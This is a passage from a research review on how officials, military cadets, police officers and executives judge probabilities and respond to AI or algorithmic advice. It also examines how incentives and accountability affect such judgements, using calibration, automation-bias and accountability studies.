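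Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Friedman collected 63,130 such estimates and checked their calibration.

Officials were poor at estimating probabilities. Statements they thought 90% likely were true only about 58% of the time. When they were completely certain, giving a chance of 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

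Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a single estimate is

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. Someone who says 75% about a true statement scores 0.0625, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25. They did know something about the subjects, because the statements they rated as likelier were more often true. But they attached so much certainty to their answers that it cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. Ninety-six per cent of them would have scored better by making every answer less certain.

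Friedman could compare one group of officials with 775 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, who had taken the same survey. The online workers were roughly as overconfident as the officials. When they said they were 80% certain, they were right 55% of the time, the same figure as for the officials overall. This is unusually direct evidence that an online sample can be a fair guide to how officials judge certainty. It is also compatible with the view that elites are different, since Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor had suggested that overconfidence is one of the biases elites and other people are especially likely to share.

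The result would have been different with another sample of citizens. In the Good Judgment Project, a large study of volunteer forecasters, outcomes that participants rated 95% likely happened about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for the officials. The two groups answered different questions, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a researcher who used these volunteers as stand-ins for colonels would probably have concluded that colonels are fairly well calibrated. Readers of a paired experiment need to know whether "the public" means students, paid online workers or enthusiasts.

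Most of the statements were about current facts, but governments often need forecasts, so Friedman included some predictions. The officials were even more overconfident about those, though the questions may have been harder. He also had some participants answer in words instead of numbers, and statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

The wording of a question also mattered. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%, because officials tended to find whichever claim they read too plausible. A health minister who reads only about the chance of a severe flu season may therefore overestimate it, and could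 benefit from also seeing the chance of a mild one.

### Two minutes of training

Experience can correct overconfidence only if people find out how often they were wrong. Friedman suggests that officials stay overconfident partly because they rarely get such feedback, and he reports that the idea of receiving it was new to every group he surveyed. If this explanation is right, twenty years in government would not necessarily make a minister less overconfident, because ministers seldom give probabilities that anyone later checks.

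To see whether information could help, Friedman randomly chose 689 officials to read about the overconfidence of earlier participants before taking the survey. The material included a graph of the earlier results and took about two minutes to read. Another 643 officials took the survey without reading it. The average Brier score was 0.274 among those who read the material and 0.291 among those who did not, an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation. Nearly all of the improvement came from officials giving less extreme answers.

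This is good evidence that a brief warning changes how real officials answer, but the improvement was modest. Even the trained officials did worse on average than if they had answered 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so it is unknown whether the improvement lasted even a week.

The officials also had less reason to think hard about a survey than about a real decision, and Friedman treats their answers as evidence of intuition. Work done through an organisation's normal procedures can look very different. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian government intelligence unit made in its regular work, and found them underconfident. An experiment could therefore recruit the right kind of people and still get the direction of their error wrong, because it left out the drafting and review that their judgements normally go through.

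### The staffers and the opinion poll

In the winter of 2022–23, Peez and Bethke asked 253 US foreign-policy practitioners whether they supported increasing existing US sanctions on Russia over the invasion of Ukraine (*Does Public Opinion on Foreign Policy Affect Elite Preferences?*, 2023). A random subset first saw polling in which 80% of the public was in favour. Support was 68.0% among those who did not see the poll and 76.3% among those who did, a difference of 8.3 percentage points.

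*Elite-Public Gaps on Salient Foreign Policy Issues* compared these participants, whom Peez describes as executive staffers, with 1,004 members of the public in the same experiment. Support among the public began at 54.8%, and the poll raised it by 15.6 points. This suggests that government staff are about half as responsive to polls as other people.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. If half of each group saw the poll, a simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −5 to 20 points for the 7.3-point gap. The poll may have had the same effect on both groups, or the true gap may be more than twice the estimate. The sample of 253 is large for elite research but too small to establish whether the poll affected the two groups differently.

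Support among the staffers also had less room to rise. Without the poll, about 32% of them did not support more sanctions, and the 8.3-point rise equals about a quarter of that share. The equivalent figure for the public is about a third, so the gap looks considerably smaller by this measure. Peez and Bethke discuss this ceiling effect as a reason the staffers moved less than elites in other studies. They add that the issue was prominent and that many staffers may already have known what the public thought. The gaps shrank when Peez matched the staffers with similar members of the public.

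These explanations would apply to ministers too. A health minister who has already heard the flu forecast from two colleagues and taken it into account may not react when it appears in a submission. An observer could mistake this for resistance to forecasts.

### Four questions to ask about a sample

Readers can judge most samples by checking who was invited to take part, who did, what rank the participants held and whether any had made a comparable decision.

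Samples described as "elite" are often broader than the word suggests. Kertzer's collection covers current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. Friedman's covers more than forty countries, but all are NATO allies or partners, and he says the findings may not apply to states such as China. A paper that describes its participants only as "policymakers" does not give readers enough detail to apply its results to a cabinet.

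People who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. Surveys of elites often have low response rates, and the busiest people are probably the most likely to ignore them. Friedman largely avoided this problem because the colleges included his survey in their courses, and more than 90% of most groups took part. Another risk with online surveys is that an assistant fills them in. Researchers can rule this out by visiting participants in person, but Guntermann and Lenz found that the in-person studies in Kertzer's collection gave much the same results as the rest.

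Rank matters because people at different levels do different work. Colonels and staffers prepare the choices that ministers make, so an experiment on them may be direct evidence about the people who handle a forecast before it reaches the minister, but it is only indirect evidence about the minister. In the flu case, Friedman's results are better evidence about the officials who turned a 70% forecast into "likely" than about the committee that set the number of doses.

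The hardest subjects to find are those who have made comparable decisions. Sitting politicians vote on public programmes, so the loan task in the study by Sheffer and colleagues was close to their ordinary work. Friedman's officials judged facts relevant to their profession, but nothing depended on their answers. Ten former health ministers who had each ordered vaccine before a winter would be a better match for the flu decision than a thousand colonels. But with only ten, a researcher would learn more by asking how they had read the forecasts than by splitting them into two groups and comparing averages.

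## How officials, officers and executives respond to AI advice

A few researchers have given advice labelled as coming from AI to army cadets, police officers, civil servants and business executives. These people are closer to power than online workers, but none were ministers. Where researchers compared them with ordinary citizens, the cadets and professionals generally followed AI advice less, though it is harder to tell whether they were right to do so.

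### Cadets and wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of about the same age who had also attended university. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether the aircraft in each of ten pictures was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer.

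The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right. They also told participants either that the adviser had been tested extensively or that it was still being tested. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see from the picture whether the AI was wrong.

Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds (20 of 516), less than half the public's rate of 9.0% (143 of 1,592). Both groups rejected correct advice far more often and at similar rates, the cadets in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%.

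Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression, which estimates the difference between the groups while holding traits such as age, sex and practice scores constant. It predicts that cadets follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. These rates are about twice as high as the earlier ones because the regression uses only the rounds with wrong advice. The 3.9% is a share of all the easier AI rounds, and the advice was right in about half of those.

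The 8.3% is therefore the better starting point for estimating how often an official would accept a bad forecast. The 3.9% depends on how often the AI was wrong, which the researchers set at about half the time. If a real system gave wrong advice in one case out of 20, people who followed 8.3% of that wrong advice would make this error in about 0.4% of all cases.

The rejection rates have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals look too large for that. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 of these rounds should have included it. The reported total is 516, but because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of the rounds that included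 it.

The totals therefore probably include rounds in which the AI agreed with an answer that was already right. A cadet who kept that answer would count as having rejected good advice. A group that never changed an answer would have a rejection rate of about 50%, so rates of 44.4% and 45.1% may show little more than that people seldom changed their answers. They are weak evidence that cadets and the public distrust AI equally. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

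A better measure would be useful, because rejecting good advice can be as harmful as accepting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this.

### Why the cadets made fewer errors

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' military education and familiarity with AI made them better calibrated, though they say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and they can expect to use such systems in combat. The cadets averaged 0.41 on a 0-to-1 index of knowledge of and experience with AI, compared with 0.25 for the public.

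The cadets were also better at the task. In five practice rounds without time pressure, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. Participants who recognise an aircraft have more reason to defend their answer than those who are guessing. The cadets' lower error rate might therefore come from skill at identifying aircraft and have little to do with AI. The difference in error rates remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

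However, anyone whose first answer was wrong could not be misled into switching to that same answer. The public were less accurate, so they probably had fewer chances to be misled than the cadets, and the cadets' real advantage may be larger than the difference in percentages.

The two groups also took the survey three years apart. The public data come from an earlier study by two of the same researchers, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), which ran the aircraft experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. The cadets took part in May 2025, when many people had already seen a chatbot give a confident wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. But attitudes may have changed more than understanding. The public tended to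 agree that AI is more accurate than humans, while the cadets tended slightly to disagree. West Point or three years of news about AI could explain that difference. So could differences between Americans and people in other countries, since the public sample came from nine countries and the regression does not adjust for country.

Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias follows a curve resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they know. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets, who know more about AI, are further along this curve. If so, knowledge of AI might predict who followed wrong advice, but it made no detectable difference in the regression on the cadets and the members of the public matched with them. That counts somewhat against the explanation, although a linear regression can miss a curved relationship.

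Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The public hardly responded to the difference (11.7% and 11.4%). The label was uninformative in this experiment, because the advisers described as tested were wrong just as often as the others. Kahn and colleagues count the response in the cadets' favour, which is reasonable, since a well-tested system normally deserves more trust. But a health department that wrote "validated model" above its flu forecast might get the same response even if the validation was poor.

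Neither group changed its answers significantly more for the AI than for the human analyst. Some of the apparent automation bias here may therefore be a general willingness to take advice.

The study is more limited as evidence about leaders than its military setting suggests. The cadets were students, about 23 years old on average, who were preparing to become second lieutenants. They earned a little course credit for finishing the survey, regardless of their accuracy. They could also check the advice by looking at the picture, while a health minister cannot check a flu forecast as directly. In the vaccine case, the result probably transfers only to the department's epidemiologists, who can recognize a bad forecast, if it transfers at all.

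### Dutch citizens and civil servants

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) used a task closer to ordinary government. Dutch participants imagined sitting on a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting the teacher's performance. Some read that an algorithm had produced the scores, others that consultants had, and everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to believe.

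The researchers ran this experiment on one group of citizens in February 2020 and another that March. In February 2021 they repeated it with 1,345 civil servants from ministries, local government, the police and other public bodies. In the second and third studies, they also varied the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. Half the participants saw a typical Dutch name and half saw El Amrani, a common name among Dutch citizens with a Moroccan background. The table gives the share of participants who followed the score and let that teacher go.

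| | Citizens, February 2020 | Citizens, March 2020 | Civil servants, February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's score | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Consultants' score | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Low score, Dutch name | – | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Low score, Moroccan name | – | 12.3% | 5.0% |

The result in the first two rows repeated across the studies. People did not follow the algorithm significantly more than the consultants in any of them. The citizens followed the two about equally, and the civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less. In every group, most participants chose to let go the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

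Because the studies compared algorithmic scores with consultants' scores, they are fairly good evidence that calling a score algorithmic gives it no special authority. The combined margin of error for the two citizen studies still allows an effect of a few percentage points in either direction. The studies are weaker evidence about automation bias in the sense of mistaken reliance on a score, because nobody knew which teacher would really do worst. If the scores were as accurate as participants were told, most of those who overrode them may have been wrong.

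Researchers have found plenty of automation bias among pilots and medical staff. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that these people have learned to trust automated systems by using reliable ones every day, and that officials might also become more deferential with experience. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, offers some support for this. It reported that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

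In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that lay people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than from a person. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. This is the clearest reason not to treat the civil servants' scepticism as better judgement, since they may have followed less bad advice simply because they followed less advice overall.

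### Advice that fits what people already believe

The surname rows in the table test for selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes or wants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected participants to accept a low score more readily if it matched a negative stereotype, and citizens did. Those of Dutch descent followed the low score 12.3% of the time when the teacher had a Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one.

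The evidence is thin, however. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of an effect in the opposite direction. The researchers had announced this test in advance, which makes it legitimate, but a conventional two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.083, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Most of the difference came from participants who believed that consultants had produced the scores (12.9% against 6.2%). Among those who believed that an algorithm had produced them, the gap was one percentage point (11.6% against 10.6%). The study was too small to establish that the two kinds of advice differ in this respect.

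Among the civil servants, the effect reversed. They were less likely to follow the low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name, and this time the difference was significant in a two-sided test.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal may explain the reversal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm to flag applications for closer checking, and nationality was one of its inputs. Officials wrongly accused large numbers of families, many of foreign descent, of fraud and ordered some to repay tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary report in December 2020 called it an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in mid-January 2021. The civil servants took the survey soon afterwards, in the first three weeks of February.

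That probably made a difference. When the researchers asked for an example of public bodies using algorithms, a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between the algorithm and the consultants was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and could easily be due to chance. This fits the idea that the scandal made officials distrust algorithms, although people who follow such matters may already have distrusted them.

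Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal is the most plausible explanation for the surname result too. They also discuss whether professional training had made civil servants less prejudiced than citizens, and whether civil servants were trying to look unprejudiced in a survey run by a government-owned research programme. The data cannot show which explanation is right, because the researchers changed the people, the date and the survey panel together. A survey of civil servants in early 2020, or of citizens in February 2021, would have separated some of these explanations.

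Anyone applying this research to a cabinet therefore has to consider recent events in that government. A health minister whose predecessor resigned over a faulty model will probably treat the next model differently than other ministers would. The civil servants' distrust in February 2021 is also not a permanent trait, and the study cannot show how long it lasted.

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested whether professional experience has a similar effect to stereotypes. In the study, 124 Dutch police officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and for each crime chose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two. The researchers already knew from interviews which place experienced officers would favour. After a cash-machine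 robbery, for instance, officers expect the suspects to drive for the motorway.

On a scale from 1 to 7, officers trusted recommendations that matched this professional judgement about 0.4 points more than those that did not. Explanations of the system's reasoning did not detectably increase their trust. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, but this is only a correlation.

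In the experiment by Selten and colleagues, police officers' average trust in AI recommendations that contradicted their professional judgement was between 4.7 and 5.0, still above the middle of the scale. The study's conclusion that officers trust AI recommendations only when these confirm what they already thought is therefore too strong. The officers' preference for confirming recommendations may not have been a bias. Someone who has good reason to expect the suspects on the motorway also has good reason to doubt a system that sends patrol cars elsewhere. The experiment cannot show that the officers were too attached to their own views, because the suspects were fictional and had no real location to check the officers' judgement against.

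People without firm views may respond differently. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) describes experiments in which Democrats and Republicans used politically biased language models while making political decisions. In one experiment, on unfamiliar topics, the models' bias influenced participants' opinions and decisions whether or not it matched their own politics. This seems to differ from the police study's findings, possibly because the officers had years of experience with fleeing suspects, while these participants had probably never thought about the topics before.

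Ministers deal with both familiar and unfamiliar subjects in the same week. On the issue that brought them into politics, they will probably accept a forecast that supports their side and look for faults in one that does not, as the police officers' ratings suggest. A minister who was running the transport department last month may have nothing to compare a flu vaccine forecast with. A department worried about selective adherence should pay most attention to the minister's favourite subjects, but the biased-model experiments suggest that a slanted summary could do more harm on unfamiliar ones.

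### Executives, ChatGPT and one share price

The most senior participants were probably the nearly 300 managers and executives in an experiment reported in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, *Harvard Business Review*, 2025). They forecast the share price of Nvidia, which makes chips for AI. Some then discussed it with peers while others consulted ChatGPT, and all of them forecast again. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their old ones. Those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate.

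The finding on accuracy is weak, even with nearly 300 participants, because everyone forecast the same share price. Suppose the share stands at $100, the peer groups forecast $102 on average and the ChatGPT users forecast $110. The peer groups will be more accurate if the price ends at $98, but the ChatGPT users will be more accurate if good news takes it to $112, although nobody reasoned differently. Recruiting another 3,000 executives would not help, because one price would still determine how accurate every forecast was. The researchers would need many different questions, preferably with some prices that rise and some that fall. Even in the forecasting trial by Schoenegger and colleagues, which had six questions, the Bitcoin question alone changed how the two assistants compared.

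The experiment is better evidence about confidence. The executives revised their forecasts before anybody knew the eventual price, so the difference between the two groups' revisions does not depend on how the share performed. Each participant also adds information, because each is a separate case of someone changing their mind after a consultation. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that consulting ChatGPT made these executives more confident and that talking to peers made them more cautious. Calling the first group overconfident is a slightly stronger claim, because it requires a standard for how confident they should have been.

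The optimism might not carry over to other subjects. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that the AI relied on historical trends, and Nvidia's price had climbed steeply for years. Relying on past trends might also make a forecast for a declining industry too gloomy. They also suggest that executives treated the AI as an authority and that the AI lacked the emotional caution that made their peers hesitate. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment only compared consulting the AI with consulting peers and did not test each cause separately.

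Of the studies in this section, this one is the closest to a minister putting a question directly to a chatbot. The executives were used to making decisions with incomplete information, and the alternative to AI was a conversation with colleagues, which ministers also have. But cabinet colleagues are often rivals for money or promotion, so discussing a forecast with them may not have the same moderating effect. Overconfidence also had no consequences for the executives in the exercise, whereas in the vaccine case it might lead to a million extra doses.

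### What policymakers say they want

Some studies examine what kind of AI assistance senior people would accept, without giving them any advice to act on. Burlacu's *GenAI: Substitute or Complement in Evidence Synthesis* reports a discrete choice experiment with 813 Italian policymakers. In this kind of experiment, participants repeatedly choose between two options whose features vary, so that researchers can work out how much each feature matters to them.

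*Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis* (Bazzoli, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment. Participants imagined that they had three months to develop a policy proposal and needed a summary of the scientific evidence. They made eight choices, each between two summaries that could come from experts, an AI model, or an AI model with expert review. The AI-only summaries took a day to two weeks and cost €250 to €2,000, while the expert summaries took two weeks to two months and cost up to €4,000. Half of the participants read that the AI model had been validated for this purpose.

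The policymakers strongly disliked summaries made by AI alone, even after the researchers accounted for savings in time and money. They liked AI with expert review best, ahead of experts working without AI. Telling them that the model had been validated made them more willing to accept AI, much as a description of extensive testing did with the West Point cadets. The researchers had registered a plan to compare political and administrative roles, and Burlacu reports that the effects did not vary with institutional role. This is slight evidence that politicians and officials want similar things from AI, but without the margins of error nobody can tell how large a difference the study might have missed.

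If everyone on the 13,000-name contact list was invited, only about 6% took part, so the people who answered may have been unusually interested in the subject. A more basic limitation is that choosing a summary is different from using one. A minister may insist that experts check every AI summary and still believe an unchecked answer read on a phone ten minutes before a meeting.

Soldiers give similar answers. Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025) reports a conjoint experiment in the US military, in which participants again react to descriptions with varying features. Kahn and colleagues cite it alongside related work on cadets, and say the two show that some military respondents trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of its proper use and oversight. This helps predict which systems officers would approve, but is less useful for predicting what they would do when given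 a recommendation.

No published experiment appears to have given AI advice to elected politicians and measured whether they followed it or made better decisions. One may exist in a journal that few people in this field read, but none of the main studies cites one. Recruiting politicians is possible, since Sheffer and colleagues persuaded sitting politicians in three countries to complete decision tasks, though these did not involve AI.

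Two studies that appear from their titles to fill this gap do not measure how officials respond to AI advice. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023 on their opinions about AI as an issue, and found, for example, that Republicans were less supportive of government regulation of AI. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compares the reasoning of commercial language models with the explanatory memoranda attached to Romanian bills. This can show whether a model would make a competent adviser to a legislator, but not how the legislator would react to its advice.

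### How far each study is from a cabinet

The participants' rank only partly determines how far an experiment is from a real decision. In the Dutch school experiment, for instance, the citizens were arguably closer to the real decision than the civil servants were, because parents and other lay people sit on Dutch school boards. The last column of the table therefore considers the task as well as the people.

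| Study | Sample | Task | Result | Distance from a cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | Identify aircraft in seconds | Cadets followed less of the wrong AI advice (8.3% against 18.2%) | Very far: students who could check the answer by eye |
| Selten and colleagues | 124 Dutch police officers | Choose where to intercept suspects | More trust in advice that matched professional judgement | Far: experienced staff, but an operational choice |
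| Logg, Minson and Moore | National security professionals and lay people | Make forecasts with advice | Professionals gave the algorithm less weight and lost accuracy | Moderate: people who might brief a minister |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | 1,509 citizens, then 1,345 civil servants | Choose which teacher to let go | No extra trust in algorithms; the stereotype effect reversed among civil servants | Moderate: real officials, but an imagined decision made alone |
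| Parra-Moyano and colleagues | Nearly 300 managers and executives | Forecast one share price | More confidence after ChatGPT, more caution after talking to peers | Moderate: senior people, but nothing to decide |
| Burlacu | 813 Italian policymakers | Choose between evidence summaries | AI with expert review preferred to either alone | Close in people, far in task: no advice to follow or reject |

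## Allowing for high stakes and personal accountability

Economists have tested whether higher stakes reduce errors by varying how much they pay participants. Large payments make people try harder, but the extra effort removes surprisingly few errors. People often object to laboratory findings on the grounds that a minister would take more care than a cadet earning course credit, because more depends on the answer. This objection assumes that people try harder when the stakes are high and that trying harder removes their errors.

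### What large payments change

*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that compared participants on different levels of performance pay, including none. Most often, pay made no difference to average performance. It helped on tasks where effort alone improves the result. In one study, people memorised 28 checks that an accountant might look for in an audit. Those who earned money for each correct item recalled 12.0, and those on a flat fee recalled 9.8. Pay usually helped little on problems that people lacked the skill to solve.

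One of the studies closely resembles an experiment on AI advice. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to predict from grades which students had won honours. They gave some participants a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and warned them that it was hard to beat. Participants with no money at stake generally used the formula and got 66% right. Those who earned money for accuracy tended to abandon it and got 63% right. The difference is small, and Camerer and Hogarth say that findings of harm from incentives need replication. Still, the result suggests that a minister who cares more about a forecast might use it less well, by adding too much personal judgement.

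Most of these payments were small. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested much larger ones on 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student answered two questions that tested for one bias, with no bonus, and then two that tested for another, with a bonus for a right answer. The researchers randomly assigned sessions to a bonus of about $1.30 or one of about $130, slightly more than the median participant's monthly income.

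Some of the questions tested whether people neglect base rates. In one, 1% of women aged 40 have breast cancer. A screening test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is

(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%

Most people's answers are much too high because they overlook how rare the disease is. Other questions were easier but had a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but 10 comes to mind first.

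| Task | Right with small bonus | Change with large bonus | Largest gain within the margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting wrong answer | 38% | +10 points | 18 points |
| Base rates, stated as percentages | 11% | −3 points | 4 points |
| Base rates, stated as counts with a diagram | 25% | +8 points | 18 points |
| Testing an abstract rule | 19% | −5 points | 3 points |
| Testing a familiar rule | 59% | +3 points | 14 points |

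The large bonus made students spend 39% longer on each question, but only the improvement on questions with a tempting wrong answer was statistically significant. In a sixth task, an irrelevant number influenced students' estimates just as much under the large bonus as under the small one. The average gain over the five tasks in the table was 3.7 points, with a margin of error from roughly zero to eight, so a modest benefit is possible. It would still be smaller than the 25% improvement that 68 researchers and economics students predicted, on average, when Enke and colleagues surveyed them.

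The pattern suggests that high stakes may help ministers catch obvious errors in AI advice but do little about subtle ones. An absurd flu forecast is like the bat-and-ball question, because a minister can spot the mistake by looking again. A forecast based on a misread vaccination table is more like the cancer question, because the minister needs to know how to check it. This is an inference, since the Nairobi students received no advice.

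### How a bonus differs from a war or a lost office

The students could win a month's income but could not lose one. Camerer and Hogarth note that university ethics committees object strongly to experiments that impose losses, so researchers don't know how the effect of possibly losing money differs from that of possibly earning it. A minister, by contrast, earns the same salary whether or not the flu forecast is right, but a disastrous winter could end the minister's career.

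In a war or a recession, other people suffer most of the harm. A decision can therefore have very high stakes for the country and low ones for the person making it, especially if the harm will appear ten years later. Money cannot reproduce the feeling of being responsible for deaths, so we cannot learn from payment experiments whether that feeling makes a leader more careful or only more anxious. Pressure sometimes makes skilled people perform worse. Camerer and Hogarth mention that professional basketball players make a smaller share of their free throws in playoff games than in the regular season.

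The experiments were also short. Camerer and Hogarth think the experiments may understate the effect of incentives elsewhere, because people outside the laboratory have time to practise, take classes or seek advice. A health minister who distrusts a forecast can telephone an epidemiologist or commission a second model. This seems the best argument that high stakes improve decisions more in government than in Nairobi. But the improvement would come from outside help, and a minister with ten minutes to decide would get very little of it. Without evidence that leaders seek such help, anyone adjusting a laboratory estimate for high stakes should assume more effort but only slightly fewer errors.

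### How accountability changes judgement

The Nairobi students made their mistakes in private, whereas ministers must defend their decisions to others. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when expecting to defend a decision reduces biases, has no effect or makes them worse. They concluded that the result depends on the audience, what it judges and when people learn they will have to answer to it.

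People think most self-critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and about how people reach their decisions. In an interview with Beck (2017), Philip Tetlock, one of the two psychologists who wrote the review, added that people need to respect the audience. He also said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

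Tetlock's explanation is that people avoid mental effort when they can. People who know what their audience thinks can just agree with it, which produces conformity, but those who don't know have to anticipate objections from several directions. In one early experiment, making people accountable to an audience whose views they didn't know stopped them from giving too much weight to the evidence they read first in a legal case.

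The timing of accountability matters because people who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons why they were right. Suppose the health minister tells parliament in June that two million doses will be enough, and a worse forecast arrives in August. Expecting hostile questions may make it harder for the minister to admit that the order was too small. If the minister had been thinking about those questions in May, they might have improved the decision.

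Professionals are also prone to conformity. In *Do the Right Thing*, account, research and creative staff from advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could encourage them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A minister's staff might likewise make more use of an AI forecast that the minister will welcome.

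People under process accountability must show that they decided sensibly, while people under outcome accountability are judged by what happened. Lerner and Tetlock favour process accountability because someone judged only on the outcome may become defensive about a decision that is going badly. But a ministry that asked only about process might get well-documented but poor forecasts. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) compared the two in a forecasting study. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for process, and they shared knowledge better than those accountable only for outcomes. A combination therefore looks sensible for the analyst who runs the flu model.

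Ministers answer to several audiences at once. The table applies Lerner and Tetlock's scheme to four of these audiences. Its entries are reasoned guesses, since the research behind the scheme did not include ministers.

| Audience | Does the minister know its views? | What it mainly judges | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Usually | Whether the decision suits the party | Conformity |
| Press | Often | The outcome, especially a visible failure | Choosing what is easiest to defend |
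| Parliament | Usually, for each side | The outcome and the minister's earlier statements | Self-justification |
| Public inquiry | Seldom | How the minister decided, with the outcome known | Careful thought, if the minister expects an inquiry |

An inquiry comes closest to the helpful combination. Although it takes place years after the decision, it can still influence a minister who expects it when deciding. However, most decisions never lead to an inquiry. The party and the press react within days, so their opinions are probably on the minister's mind more often. If an experiment makes participants "accountable" by telling them that a neutral researcher will ask for their reasons, it therefore resembles an inquiry more than it resembles the accountability ministers usually face.

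### Accountability and automation bias

In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA studied how accountability affects the use of automated advice. In *Automation*, a report to the agency, Skitka described an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated aircraft. Half of them had an automated aid that signaled when to respond to events on the screen. Skitka told these students that the aid was sometimes wrong but that the other instruments were always right.

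The aid gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. They did so even though they believed that only about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same events. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

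These students followed wrong advice far more often than the West Point cadets did. They had to keep a moving target centred while watching the instruments, which left them little attention for checking the advice. In that respect, they may have resembled a busy minister more than the cadets did.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants who had to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both types. This is the most direct experimental evidence that accountability can reduce automation bias. But the participants, like the cadets, could check the advice directly, which a minister usually cannot do.

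The result was less clear for professional pilots. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. The experiment may have added little to the responsibility pilots already feel for their passengers. Ministers, too, are already highly accountable, so the benefit seen in students who started with almost no accountability may not apply to them.

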